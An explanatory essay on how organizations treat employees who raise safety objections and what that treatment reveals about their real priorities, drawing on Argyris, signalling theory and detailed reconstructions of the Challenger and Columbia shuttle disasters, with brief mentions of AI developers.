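# How organizations treat safety dissenters, and what it shows about their priorities

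## What the treatment of dissenters is supposed to show

A safety dissenter is a member of an organization who objects to one of its decisions on safety grounds, either internally or publicly. A dissenter who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as a senior manager, a board member or a regulator, is a whistleblower, though legal definitions are narrower and vary by statute. Rocket manufacturers, aircraft makers, nuclear plants and AI developers commonly say they want staff to raise safety objections. How they treat staff who do is one of the few signs outsiders can see of how much priority they give to safety.

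Investors, legislators and job applicants may have to rely on a company's promise to test its product thoroughly and delay the release if the tests go badly. They cannot tell from the wording whether the company would keep that promise if doing so cost fifty million dollars or let a competitor release first, because a company that would break the promise might well word it the same way.

Published values are generally a poor guide to practice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* compared the official values of large companies with what employees wrote in more than 1.2 million Glassdoor reviews. It ranked the companies on each of nine common values, first by how much the official statement emphasized the value and then by how favorably employees wrote about it. The correlations between the two rankings were all very weak, and four (for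 collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity) were negative. The article concludes that there is no correlation, which slightly overstates the result, because the weak positive correlations for agility, innovation and respect were statistically distinguishable from zero. People who post reviews are also not a random sample of staff, and the comparison bears on safety only indirectly. But the article names Boeing, which had listed safety among its "enduring values", as one of the companies whose scandals support skepticism about official values.

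### Stated rules and working rules

The usual terms for this gap come from Chris Argyris, a Harvard professor of education and organizational behavior, and his collaborator Donald Schön. A person's espoused theory of action is the set of rules they say they act on. Their theory-in-use is the set of rules an observer would infer from what they actually do. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, Argyris (1991) wrote that people "consistently act inconsistently" without noticing.

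In *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, Argyris (1982) describes a seminar exercise that shows how this happens. He gave fifteen top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation some of what a manager, Y, had said to X, an older colleague whose work had fallen below standard. The officers found Y blunt and insensitive, and predicted that X would become defensive and learn nothing. Argyris then asked them to write out how they would tell Y this. In their scripts, they judged Y without asking for Y's side, which they had advised Y not to do to X. When he pointed this out, they reacted with surprise and disbelief. Argyris reported the same result from 27 groups, totaling just under 1,000 people.

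Argyris gave two reasons why people miss the contradiction. Skilled reasoning becomes second nature, so people seldom examine it until something goes wrong. When something does go wrong, subordinates often find it safest to play the error down. In one case he describes, managers at every level "rounded out" the sentences in their reports so as not to upset the people at the top. The resulting error cost millions of dollars and closed major facilities, and managers lower down had known about it for several years.

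A chief executive who says that safety comes first may believe it, even if the company then pushes out an engineer for holding up a release. The executive may remember the engineer as someone who was simply hard to work with. The punishment of a dissenter is therefore weak evidence that the executive is a hypocrite. Outsiders also learn little about what the company will do from an interview in which the executive seems honest.

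Argyris wrote about individuals. For organizations, the corresponding terms are *espoused value*, a priority that an organization states in its policies, speeches or charters, and *enacted value*, the priority that its decisions show when values conflict. Employees draw this distinction too. According to Zohar and Luria's (2005) study of how staff come to share a view of how much safety counts, *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, workers discount what management declares and look at what it does when safety competes with speed. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety*, Dov Zohar describes a company where a safety vision statement hangs on the wall but workers hear about how much they produce and how fast.

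### The argument from costly choices

The case for watching dissenters begins with the choice they force. On most days a manager can favor both safety and the schedule, and nobody learns which comes first. Once an engineer has said that a particular launch or release is unsafe, somebody has to delay it, change it or go ahead over the objection. That decision sacrifices revenue, the timetable, the company's reputation or some margin of safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) addresses the same pressure. It recommends training supervisors partly because staff may come to think that cost-cutting makes their bosses less receptive to concerns that are expensive or slow to resolve.

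Choosing safety at such a moment is informative because the organization has to give something up to do it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in an October 2023 brief. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender if the sender fails to follow through. A published commitment can qualify if customers, voters or regulators will punish the company for breaking it, which CSET calls tying hands. But they can punish only the breaches they hear about, and the person in a position to tell them is often a dissenter. A company that silences its dissenters can therefore break its promises with less risk of punishment.

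When a claim requires no sacrifice, listeners may learn nothing from it, because a speaker who would benefit from being believed can make it whether or not it is true. In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm that wants to give a demanding job to an applicant, Sally, only if her ability is high. If Sally would be miserable in a job beyond her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can simply ask. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can hardly monitor her performance, Sally will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. General statements about safety mostly have the same problem, since a company that puts safety first and a company that puts the schedule first both want the public to believe that safety comes first. Farrell and Rabin add that even vague talk can carry some information when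 the interests of speaker and listener partly overlap.

An action can distinguish the two companies when a statement cannot. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth *R* = 10 units to each company, and delaying a launch costs *c* = 15. The company that puts the schedule first gives no weight to the accident it might avoid, so it would lose 5 by delaying for show, and it launches. The safety-minded company values avoiding the accident at *v* = 8, so it gains 18 from a delay that costs 15, and it waits. In general, the delay distinguishes the companies when *R* is smaller than *c* but larger than *c* − *v*.

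If the delay had cost only 4, both companies would have accepted it for the sake of their reputations, so a concession that costs little is weak evidence that a company values safety. If a company expects nobody outside to hear of the decision, *R* is zero, and a company that delays anyway must value safety at more than the cost of waiting. Decisions that managers made in private, and that came out later through an inquiry or a lawsuit, are therefore better evidence than decisions they made in front of the press.

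*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a related test, which it calls *fakeability*: how hard is it to send the signal without taking the action that goes with it? An anonymous hotline is easy to fake, because a company can set one up and ignore every message. A postponed launch is hard to fake, because the postponement is itself the promised action. Keeping a dissenter on the payroll falls in between, since a company can keep paying the salary while taking away the work.

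Finally, colleagues can infer how highly an organization ranks safety from what happens to a dissenter's pay, assignments and standing, and they are likely to remember it. Zohar and Luria argue that when supervisors repeatedly ignore safety issues, or attend to them only when production allows, workers similarly infer that safety ranks low and expect rewards for speed instead. In an earlier study of army field units, they found that units thought safety ranked higher when their commander settled a larger share of conflicts between safety and the mission in favor of safety.

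*Retaliation* is harm done to someone because they raised a concern. A *chilling effect* is silence among those who saw or heard what happened to someone who spoke. Retaliation is a common cause of the chilling effect, but the effect can occur without it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff study of reprisals, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, links the effect to a perception that management suppresses or discourages concerns, and lists inaction among the possible causes. The Union of Concerned Scientists read the study as proof that the commission, which polices retaliation at nuclear plants, had the problem in its own offices. Colleagues who mistake a dismissal for a reprisal will also fall silent. Clear rules matter for the same reason. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI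 dismissed in autumn 2026, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff were "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI told NPR that the three had mishandled sensitive information (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Zohar and Luria hold that only a pattern of practices, not an isolated one, can reveal priorities. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They raise two further difficulties with relying on past choices as evidence, and both also apply to companies. First, intentions change, because new people take over the decisions and because the old ones change their minds. Second, the stakes can grow larger than anything the signaler has given up so far. A company that held back a minor product for three months under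 its founder has shown little about what a successor will do with a product worth a hundred times as much.

### What else could explain the same treatment

Even a pattern of harsh treatment of dissenters does not by itself show that an organization gives safety a low priority. A reader also has to rule out at least four other explanations, which do not all explain the same thing.

The warning may have been wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission insists that employees must feel free to speak, and also accepts that not every concern is significant for safety or even valid. An organization that investigates a mistaken warning and carries on has done nothing wrong. But the mistake explains only why managers did not act on the warning, not why they punished the person who gave it. People who expect punishment for honest mistakes will wait to report a problem until they can prove it, which in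 engineering is often too late.

A dissenter may also have broken a legitimate rule, for instance by passing customers' data or trade secrets to someone who didn't need them. The breach can explain a dismissal, but it doesn't show whether the organization dealt with the danger. It also matters whether managers enforce the rule against everyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that supervisors may come to see staff who bypass the chain of command as "problem employees", and such a supervisor could use a real but trivial breach as an excuse to get rid of someone.

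The law may have dictated the company's response. Managers may have had a legal duty to keep certain information confidential, or to act against someone who disclosed it. The law can also explain good treatment. Retaliation is unlawful in the US nuclear industry, so an operator that keeps a whistleblower in the job may only be obeying the law, and its good behavior is weak evidence of what it values.

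Finally, one manager may have acted alone. Zohar and Luria found differences between work groups inside a single organization, and attributed them to the discretion supervisors have in applying company rules. A company that mostly puts safety first can therefore still have a vindictive department head. How senior managers responded once they learned of the case is usually better evidence of the company's priorities than the original act. The explanation is stronger if they reversed the punishment, and hard to maintain if they defended or promoted the department head.

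### The warning's outcome and the dissenter's outcome

Much confusion about these cases comes from conflating two outcomes. The *warning's outcome* is what the organization did about the danger that the dissenter reported. The *dissenter's outcome* is what happened to that person's career, pay and standing. The dissenter can fare well or badly whether or not the warning is heeded, which gives four combinations. "Heeded" here means that the organization changed something in response.

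| | Dissenter not punished | Dissenter punished |
|---|---|---|
| Warning heeded | Safety probably ranks high, if acting on the warning cost something. If it cost little, the case shows little. | Managers dealt with the danger and made the next report less likely, unless they punished the person for something unrelated. |
| Warning not heeded | Managers examined the warning and found it mistaken, or they put up with objections that change nothing. | The worst sign for safety if the warning was sound and the person broke no fair rule. If the warning was mistaken and the breach serious, it may be ordinary discipline. |

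The response to a warning shows more directly how much an organization values safety in practice than the treatment of the person who gave it. That treatment matters more for the future, because colleagues draw conclusions from it about speaking up. Outsiders tend to learn about the dissenter first. A dismissal is a specific event involving a named person and makes the news within days, while the only evidence of whether the danger was addressed may remain in engineering records for years. An organization that listens politely to every dissenter and dismisses none of them would look good in any count of firings, even if it changed nothing in response to their warnings.

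Judging an organization therefore starts with a single well-documented case, such as that of Roger Boisjoly, the engineer at the rocket-motor maker Morton Thiokol who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The next step is to check whether anyone answered the warning on its merits. The steps after that are to examine the contracts and policies that govern what staff may say, to separate what the law required from what the company chose, and to look at the evidence that distinguishes retaliation from ordinary discipline. All of this needs to come before moving from one case to a company's whole record, interpreting resignations and public criticism, and estimating how many dissenters outsiders never hear of. The last step is to weigh all the evidence.

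## Reconstructing a case: Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets, had argued that it was too cold to launch. The two Thiokol employees who did the most to make that argument public were Roger Boisjoly, a structural engineer who worked on the boosters' seals, and Allan McDonald, who ran the rocket-motor project and represented the company at the launch site. By May, both had lost their direct dealings with NASA, Thiokol's customer. They believed the company was punishing them for their testimony, while the company called the changes a reorganization.

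A reader can test those claims by building a dated record of the case, which lists the events in order, with the document that supports each one and the date that document was written. The document's date matters because people remember events differently once they know the outcome. A memo from July 1985 is good evidence of what its writer feared before the accident, while an essay from 1987 shows what he believed after a year of anger and publicity. The record should also note what each witness stood to gain and include both versions where witnesses conflict.

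The Challenger disaster is unusually well documented. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, questioned engineers and managers from NASA and Thiokol and published the transcripts. It also let witnesses comment on their testimony, provided they did not alter its substance. Boisjoly first gave his own account later, in a talk in January 1987, according to *Roger Boisjoly*, the web page that introduces his essays. By the time he wrote *Accountability*, one of those essays, he was suing Thiokol and hoped the suits would teach executives a lesson. A reconstruction should identify the events for which he is the only source, though the lawsuits are no reason to disbelieve him.

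Even careful sources get dates wrong. Boisjoly's *Pre-Disaster Background* dates an important earlier flight to 14 January 1985, but McDonald's notes give 24 January. Judge David Winder, who dismissed Boisjoly's lawsuits, put the Challenger launch two days too early in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc.* (1988). Neither error changes the story, but an error of that size could matter in a dispute about whether a transfer came before or after someone's testimony.

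### The joint and the warnings of 1985

Each booster consisted of stacked cylindrical segments. At each joint, 177 steel pins held the segments together, and two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, kept hot gas from escaping. The second ring was there in case the first failed. A layer of putty was supposed to shield the rings from gas at 5,800 degrees.

Boisjoly explains in *Ethical Decisions* that when the motor ignited, the pressure inside pushed the joint open by about 0.042 inches, so the rings had to move quickly to fill the widening gap. In the first 170 milliseconds, the second ring could probably still seal the joint if the first one leaked, but after that it became less likely to. Cold made the rubber harder and slower to respond, which Boisjoly compared to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He feared that on a cold day the first ring would seal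 too late for the second to help.

In January 1985, a shuttle flew with the coldest O-rings yet, at a calculated 53°F. Afterward, Boisjoly found jet-black grease between the rings of two booster joints, which meant that hot gas had got past the first ring. That June, engineers inspecting another booster found that the first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and that gas had eroded the second.

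On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, with a copy to McDonald. The memo, which his supervisor also signed, is in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*. Boisjoly called the policy of flying while engineers studied the problem "mistakenly accepted". He wrote that if the same failure occurred in a joint between segments, success would be "a jump ball" and people could die. He asked for a full-time team with real authority, because the unofficial one formed twelve days earlier had practically ceased to exist.

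Thiokol responded by setting up a seal task force with five full-time members, including Boisjoly. In August his colleague Arnold Thompson recommended thicker shims and slightly larger O-rings as a stopgap, and noted that flights were continuing. Boisjoly later complained that management gave the task force little support and let nothing interfere with making and shipping boosters. That is his own judgment, but the memo and the task force are documented, and together they show that the company acted on part of a warning while continuing to take the risk.

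Other objections left less of a written record. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager who had helped design the joint, told the Commission on 2 May 1986 that he had thought the company should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals. Asked whether he had voiced this, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." He had not put it in writing in those words. Boisjoly remembered hearing it two or three times a week in meetings late in 1985. Without Ebeling's testimony, a reader working from memos would have missed his objection.

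### The night of 27 January

Ebeling also raised the alarm about the weather. On the afternoon before the launch, he called the engineers together in Utah and then telephoned McDonald in Florida. McDonald got the forecast, which was about 26°F at the planned launch time, and asked that engineers rather than program managers decide what temperature was safe.

The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. It linked Thiokol's plant in Utah with the Kennedy Space Center and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which supervised the boosters. Lund presented the engineers' conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. That was the lowest temperature they had experience with, and nobody had measured a temperature at which the seal would fail. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get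 data on the rubber's resilience since October.

NASA's challenge had some substance. The second-worst leak had occurred on a flight at 75°F, and a motor test-fired on the ground at 36°F had not leaked. McDonald objected that technicians had filled holes in the putty by hand before the ground tests, so those tests couldn't show how a joint would behave in flight. The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, cites the statistician Edward Tufte's criticism that they did not present the performance of all the O-rings. The Commission later made that comparison and found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, and on three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer.

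Other objections were about the schedule. According to McDonald's notes, which the Commission published, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, said that NASA could not fly 24 missions a year with a 53°F limit. Mulloy conceded that he might have said, in some form, that the limit could mean waiting until April. Postponing this one launch would have disrupted the schedule much less. Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy thought it would probably be warm enough by Thursday morning, two days later. McDonald suggested waiting until the afternoon, but was told that conditions at an emergency landing site abroad ruled that out. NASA mainly stood to lose the freedom to launch on cold mornings from then on.

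George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, then asked for five minutes off the line, but the managers and engineers in Utah took about thirty.

Boisjoly testified that Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, opened this private discussion by saying they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again on a pad, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they felt that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching without polling the engineers. Lund did not deny the remark about the hats when Rogers asked him about it, so this part of the story doesn't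 depend on Boisjoly alone. Mason and Lund remembered the managers' discussion as calm and rational. Mason said the deciding factor was tests in which O-rings still sealed with large pieces cut out of them.

Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. Boisjoly later told the Commission he had had his say and accepted that managers had a right to decide. Reinartz had already chosen not to tell the next level of NASA management about Thiokol's concerns. The Commission concluded that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers were still opposed.

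McDonald's refusal to sign is the best-known part of his story, but the evidence for it is more limited than popular accounts suggest. He wrote in his notes that he told Mulloy he would not sign the recommendation and that it would have to come from the plant. Mulloy testified that he knew nothing of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster always signed such papers. These accounts could both be true if McDonald refused without being asked. He had written the notes by 13 February, when he added a dated postscript, so they are at least an early record. His refusal did not stop the recommendation, because Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it.

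McDonald also wrote that he kept arguing while he waited for the fax, citing ice on the launch pad and a storm at sea as well as the seals. Mulloy told the Commission in May that McDonald had not kept protesting after the decision. McDonald's version is stronger on this point, because Mulloy himself had testified earlier that McDonald raised the ice and the weather after the teleconference ended, in case the cold alone was not reason enough to delay.

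### Did the managers knowingly trade safety for the schedule?

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission blamed managers at both organizations for failing to prevent a predictable accident. In its view, they either knew how dangerous the joints were or ought to have known. The book notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the disaster.

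The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken rules under pressure, but she came to believe that they had mostly followed them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she explains the launch as a result of the *normalization of deviance*, in which people inside an organization gradually come to accept a departure from their original standard because it has not yet caused harm.

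The testimony shows how that could happen with the O-rings. Thiokol had designed the joint so that heat would never reach them. When the rings came back scorched, engineers tested how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, and found a margin of nearly three to one over the worst damage seen in flight. They then came to expect scorching. After gas reached a second ring in 1985, Mulloy listed the problem as a constraint on launching, which meant somebody had to resolve or waive it before each flight. He waived it six times in a row. McDonald took part too, proposing in December 1985 to drop O-ring items from the list of open problems, which he later described as an effort to cut paperwork.

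On Vaughan's account, the managers on 27 January saw a familiar problem with a known safety margin, and a new argument that fell short of their usual technical standards. They kept the matter at the level their procedures specified. Schedule pressure had already shaped what they regarded as normal, so they never had to weigh lives against a launch date.

Much of the record fits this account, but the evidence about the burden of proof fits it less well. Boisjoly and Lund ended the night on opposite sides, yet both told the Commission that a contractor normally had to show that its motor was ready. Both said that this time they were trying to prove that it would fail. If they were right, the managers abandoned an accepted rule just when it would have stopped the launch. Mulloy answered that the engineers were the ones changing the rules, because they proposed a new temperature limit on the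 eve of a launch after 24 flights without one.

Boisjoly's memo is another difficulty for Vaughan's account. Normalization describes people who no longer see a deviation as dangerous, but Boisjoly had warned Lund in writing that this one was. A defender of Vaughan could reply that Boisjoly himself had accepted further flights in warmer weather. Boisjoly testified that one of his charts that night also contained the rationale for continuing to fly.

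Vaughan makes a strong case against the idea that a few executives knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but it does much less to show that safety came first. An organization can have an enacted value that nobody in it consciously chose. If managers routinely demand more evidence to stop a launch than to go ahead with one, launching has the higher priority, even if they sincerely believe otherwise. The investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia drew on Vaughan's explanation and still blamed the organization.

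### After the disaster

McDonald spoke first. According to LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald*, he raised his hand from the back of a closed Commission hearing when a NASA official glossed over Thiokol's original objection. The main events of the next five months are below, with the evidence for each.

| 1986 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | McDonald tells the Commission about Thiokol's objection. | Commission hearing record |
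| 14 and 25 February | Boisjoly and McDonald testify at length. | Commission transcripts |
| After 14 February | Thiokol stops McDonald from returning to Marshall, where he had been working full time on the investigation. | McDonald's testimony |
| From mid-March | Thiokol keeps Boisjoly away from NASA and the main redesign work. | Boisjoly, supported by a statement from the chief executive |
| 1 May | A senior executive accuses Boisjoly of airing the company's "dirty laundry". | Boisjoly's word alone |
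| 2 May | Both men describe their new duties to the Commission, and Rogers rebukes the company. | Commission transcript |
| 10 May | The Commission publishes that testimony. | Press reports |
| 16 May | The chief executive talks to both men as if they were on probation. | Boisjoly's word alone |
| May or June | Thiokol restores McDonald's post and Boisjoly's contact with NASA. | Boisjoly, who calls it superficial |
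| 21 July | Boisjoly goes on extended sick leave. | Boisjoly's word alone |

The change in the two men's work is well supported. The Los Angeles Times article *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* quotes McDonald as saying that he had not technically been demoted: "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job." The newspaper's editorial *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers* added that he had gone from running the rocket-motor project, with many people under him, to being director of special projects with a shared staff. He also told the Commission that he had to borrow a colleague's copy of a presentation about the redesign, although one of the proposed fixes was his own.

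Edwin Garrison, the head of Thiokol's aerospace division, denied that the company had demoted anyone but admitted that it had "changed a lot of duties". The reason for the changes remained in dispute. The best evidence is a statement by Charles Locke, the chief executive, which Boisjoly's lawyers put before the court and Winder quoted in a footnote. Locke said the company was concerned because the men were testifying and being "somewhat critical of NASA", and thought it was in everyone's interest to remove them from daily contact with the agency.

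This makes it hard to argue that the changes were an ordinary reorganization. Locke described an attempt to protect relations with a customer, and may not have thought of it as punishment. But he gave the testimony as the reason, and both men lost work they valued, so the changes were retaliation whether or not anyone at Thiokol wished them ill.

Much of the evidence for what happened less formally comes from Boisjoly. In *Post-Disaster Treatment* he wrote that company lawyers advised witnesses to answer yes or no and volunteer nothing, and that he, Thompson and McDonald ignored the advice. He then upset one of the lawyers by handing a commissioner a packet of his memos. He also described colleagues who thought the testimony was damaging the company, and managers who ignored him. He believed the chief executive said at the 16 May meeting that Thiokol had been doing fine until Boisjoly and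 McDonald talked about their reassignments. No other participant's account is available to check this against.

McDonald and Mulloy gave different accounts of a confrontation they had in March. McDonald testified that Mulloy came into his office, slammed the door and demanded to know why he was giving the Commission information without going through Thiokol and NASA. Mulloy remembered shaking hands and asking, out of curiosity, why McDonald hadn't voiced his concerns to management before the launch. Both agreed that Mulloy had started the conversation. This was pressure from a NASA official, so it is evidence of how NASA treated dissenters more than of how Thiokol did.

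Rogers was furious when he heard about the engineers' new jobs. He told Kilminster that the engineers had been right and the managers wrong, and called the apparent punishment shocking. Boisjoly wrote that angry senators also scolded the company, and Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts over its treatment of the engineers.

Boisjoly stayed only briefly after Thiokol restored his duties. He testified before a House committee in June. About a month later, he took time off on an executive's advice and decided that he couldn't go back. In January 1987, he began receiving long-term disability payments of 60 percent of his salary. He became a lecturer and forensic engineer, and in 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for trying to prevent the disaster. Four years after the accident, Pennisi wrote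 in *Challenger's Whistle-Blower* that Boisjoly had become both a national hero and a "professional pariah".

Boisjoly sought $3 billion from Thiokol in two lawsuits filed on the first anniversary of the disaster, the Deseret News reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Boisjoly's Lawsuits Against Thiokol*. The judge, Winder, dismissed the cases before trial because Boisjoly's allegations, even if true, would not entitle him to damages. He did not find that Thiokol had treated Boisjoly fairly.

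The court rejected most of Boisjoly's claims. Judge Winder wrote that threatening an employee's job, discrediting him and removing him from an important position was "certainly not desirable behavior", but not outrageous enough to count as intentional infliction of emotional distress under Utah law. The federal laws against intimidating witnesses carried criminal penalties but gave the witness no right to sue. Boisjoly also claimed, on the government's behalf, that Thiokol had defrauded NASA by selling it defective motors. This claim failed because NASA already knew about the problems with the joint. None of these rulings established why the company moved him.

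### What the aftermath adds

The launch decision alone does not settle what Thiokol's managers prioritized. The engineers' data were incomplete, NASA was pressing for a launch, and managers who cared about safety could have misjudged the risk. After the accident, Thiokol could no longer justify its treatment of Boisjoly and McDonald by doubting their warning. In later tests that McDonald described to the Commission, the seals failed every time at 25°F and held every time at 55°F and above. Even though the two men had been right, Thiokol moved them away from NASA and, by their accounts, from much of the redesign.

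That is evidence of how Thiokol ranked safety against its relationship with NASA. The Commission had concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, and Locke's explanation for the transfers was similar. Both decisions, made months apart, therefore suggest that Thiokol put that relationship first. The later one may be stronger evidence, since the managers faced no launch countdown and had weeks to reconsider.

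The aftermath cannot show what Mason or Lund was thinking on 27 January. A company that had made an honest mistake might also have sidelined the people publicizing it, out of embarrassment or fear of lawsuits. So the treatment of Boisjoly and McDonald is weak evidence that anyone knowingly sacrificed safety before the launch. It is better evidence about the redesign, when keeping critics at a distance made the company more likely to miss the next mistake.

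McDonald's recovery seems to count in Thiokol's favor, but accounts of his role in redesigning the joint differ. According to the Online Archive of California's guide to his papers, he later held two vice presidencies. Most later accounts also credit him with leading the redesign. Boisjoly, however, wrote that in 1986 McDonald only got his old job back and was not in charge of the redesign, despite a press release that implied he was. The accounts may describe different periods, since Boisjoly left that summer.

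The order of events suggests that outside pressure led to McDonald's reinstatement. A week after the 2 May hearing, Garrison was still denying any demotion. Thiokol gave McDonald his post back only later, after the testimony was published and Congress criticized the company. The archive's guide credits Congress directly. With future NASA contracts at stake, Thiokol had little to lose by restoring one manager. McDonald's later promotions are harder to attribute to the events of May 1986. They may reflect real respect for his work, although a company that relied on government contracts also had a lasting reason to treat him well. The same pressure led Thiokol to restore Boisjoly's duties, but he was gone by the end of July.

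## Checking whether the warning was answered

In January 2003 Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, tried to get photographs of the space shuttle Columbia's left wing, which a piece of foam had struck during launch. NASA never took the photographs, and Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven people on board. Rocha kept his job, so anyone who judged NASA only by what happened to him would have found nothing wrong.

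Managers who care about safety may still reject a warning. Five checks help to tell whether somebody thought the rejection through.

| Check | Considered rejection | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone competent reply to the technical content? | The reply deals with the mechanism or the data in the warning. | The reply is only about the schedule or the dissenter's manner, or there is no reply. |
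| Who had to prove what? | People who want to go ahead must show that it is safe enough. | The dissenter must prove that it is dangerous. |
| Could the dissenter appeal outside the chain of command? | Someone who doesn't answer to the manager in charge of the schedule can review the decision. | The only appeal is to the managers who made the decision. |
| Did anyone record the reason? | A document from the time gives the reason and names the person who decided. | The reason appears only after something has gone wrong. |
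| Did anything change? | Managers add a test or a limit, or say what would make them reconsider. | Work goes on exactly as before. |

A technical reply is the hardest of these to fake. A manager can thank an engineer and log the concern without understanding it, but needs technical knowledge to explain why a damaged part will hold. That explanation also gives other experts a claim they can test. The reply may still be wrong, as the Thiokol managers' was on the night before the Challenger launch. Managers may also weigh cost and time, but in a considered reply they then state what risk they are accepting in exchange.

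Nobody can prove that a flight or an AI model is perfectly safe, so the test is whether the organization kept to its usual standard of proof once somebody objected. Requiring dissenters to prove danger is worst when they are asking for information. An engineer who wants a photograph or better monitoring doesn't have the evidence yet, so a manager who demands proof first makes the request almost impossible to satisfy.

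Whether anything changed is the weakest check taken alone, since a mistaken warning gives nobody a reason to change anything.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

The foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). It broke through the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the aluminum structure inside until the wing failed. The board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, so outsiders can follow the warnings almost day by day.

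Engineers reviewing video of the liftoff noticed the strike at 9:30 the next morning, but no camera had a clear view of the point of impact, so they couldn't tell how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes three attempts by engineers over the next few days to have the military photograph the wing in orbit. The head of the group reviewing the images asked a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center. Rocha, who was helping to lead the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in his own engineering department. A manager at the main shuttle contractor made the other request.

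Rocha had already sent an email four days into the flight asking whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing, but nobody answered. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists that email as the first of the eight "missed opportunities" in the board's report.

Linda Ham chaired the mission management team, the group of managers overseeing the flight. When she heard that somebody might want pictures, she asked around but found no formal requirement for them, and NASA withdrew its request to the military. The New York Times (2003) and Furniss, in the aviation magazine Flight International, both report that NASA also passed up an outside agency's offer to take the pictures, though they name different agencies.

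Rocha then drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to colleagues but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

Ham said in her defense that she never received a formal request for the images and that the subject did not come up at her team's meetings (Harwood, 2003, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*). If so, she did not read Rocha's reasoning and reject it. But she had heard enough to look for the source of the request, and she tried to establish who had made it and with what authority. Her search for an official requirement did not establish whether the engineers had a good reason to worry about the wing.

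NASA did respond to the worry about damage, but on weak evidence. An engineer who knew the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles well assured managers that foam would not do dangerous damage, but the front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a different material in which he was not an expert. The team assessing the damage also ran a computer model, but its developers had based it on impacts by far smaller pieces of debris, so the team was using it well beyond its data. Ham's team heard the results in a short verbal summary that left out most of the engineers' uncertainty.

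NASA did worse on the burden of proof. The board found that the engineers had to show the situation was unsafe, whereas shuttle managers would normally have had to show it was safe. To get the photographs, the engineers had to show a mandatory need for them, which they could hardly do without knowing how badly the foam had damaged the wing.

In principle, Rocha could appeal to NASA's safety staff, who sat in on the meetings, but they depended on the shuttle program for support and mostly kept quiet. The day after the request was withdrawn, a NASA official wrote to the military to apologize for the confusion and stress that future requests should go through official channels. The message recorded a breach of procedure but contained no assessment of the wing. The crew never inspected the damage.

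In its chapter on organizational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the attitudes and decisions of shuttle managers and engineers overconfident and "often bureaucratic in nature". It wrote that they deferred to complicated regulations rather than to the fundamentals of safety. This description fits how the imagery requests were handled better than a story about managers who knew the wing had a hole in it and took the risk.

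NASA was under pressure to keep to the schedule. It had promised to launch an important section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver counting down to that date, and program managers reported the remaining days of margin to NASA's head every month. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that the pressure was not excessive, but the workforce said it was, and the board agreed with the workforce. It is harder to show that this pressure explains why managers refused the photographs, since taking them would have caused very little disruption compared with postponing a launch.

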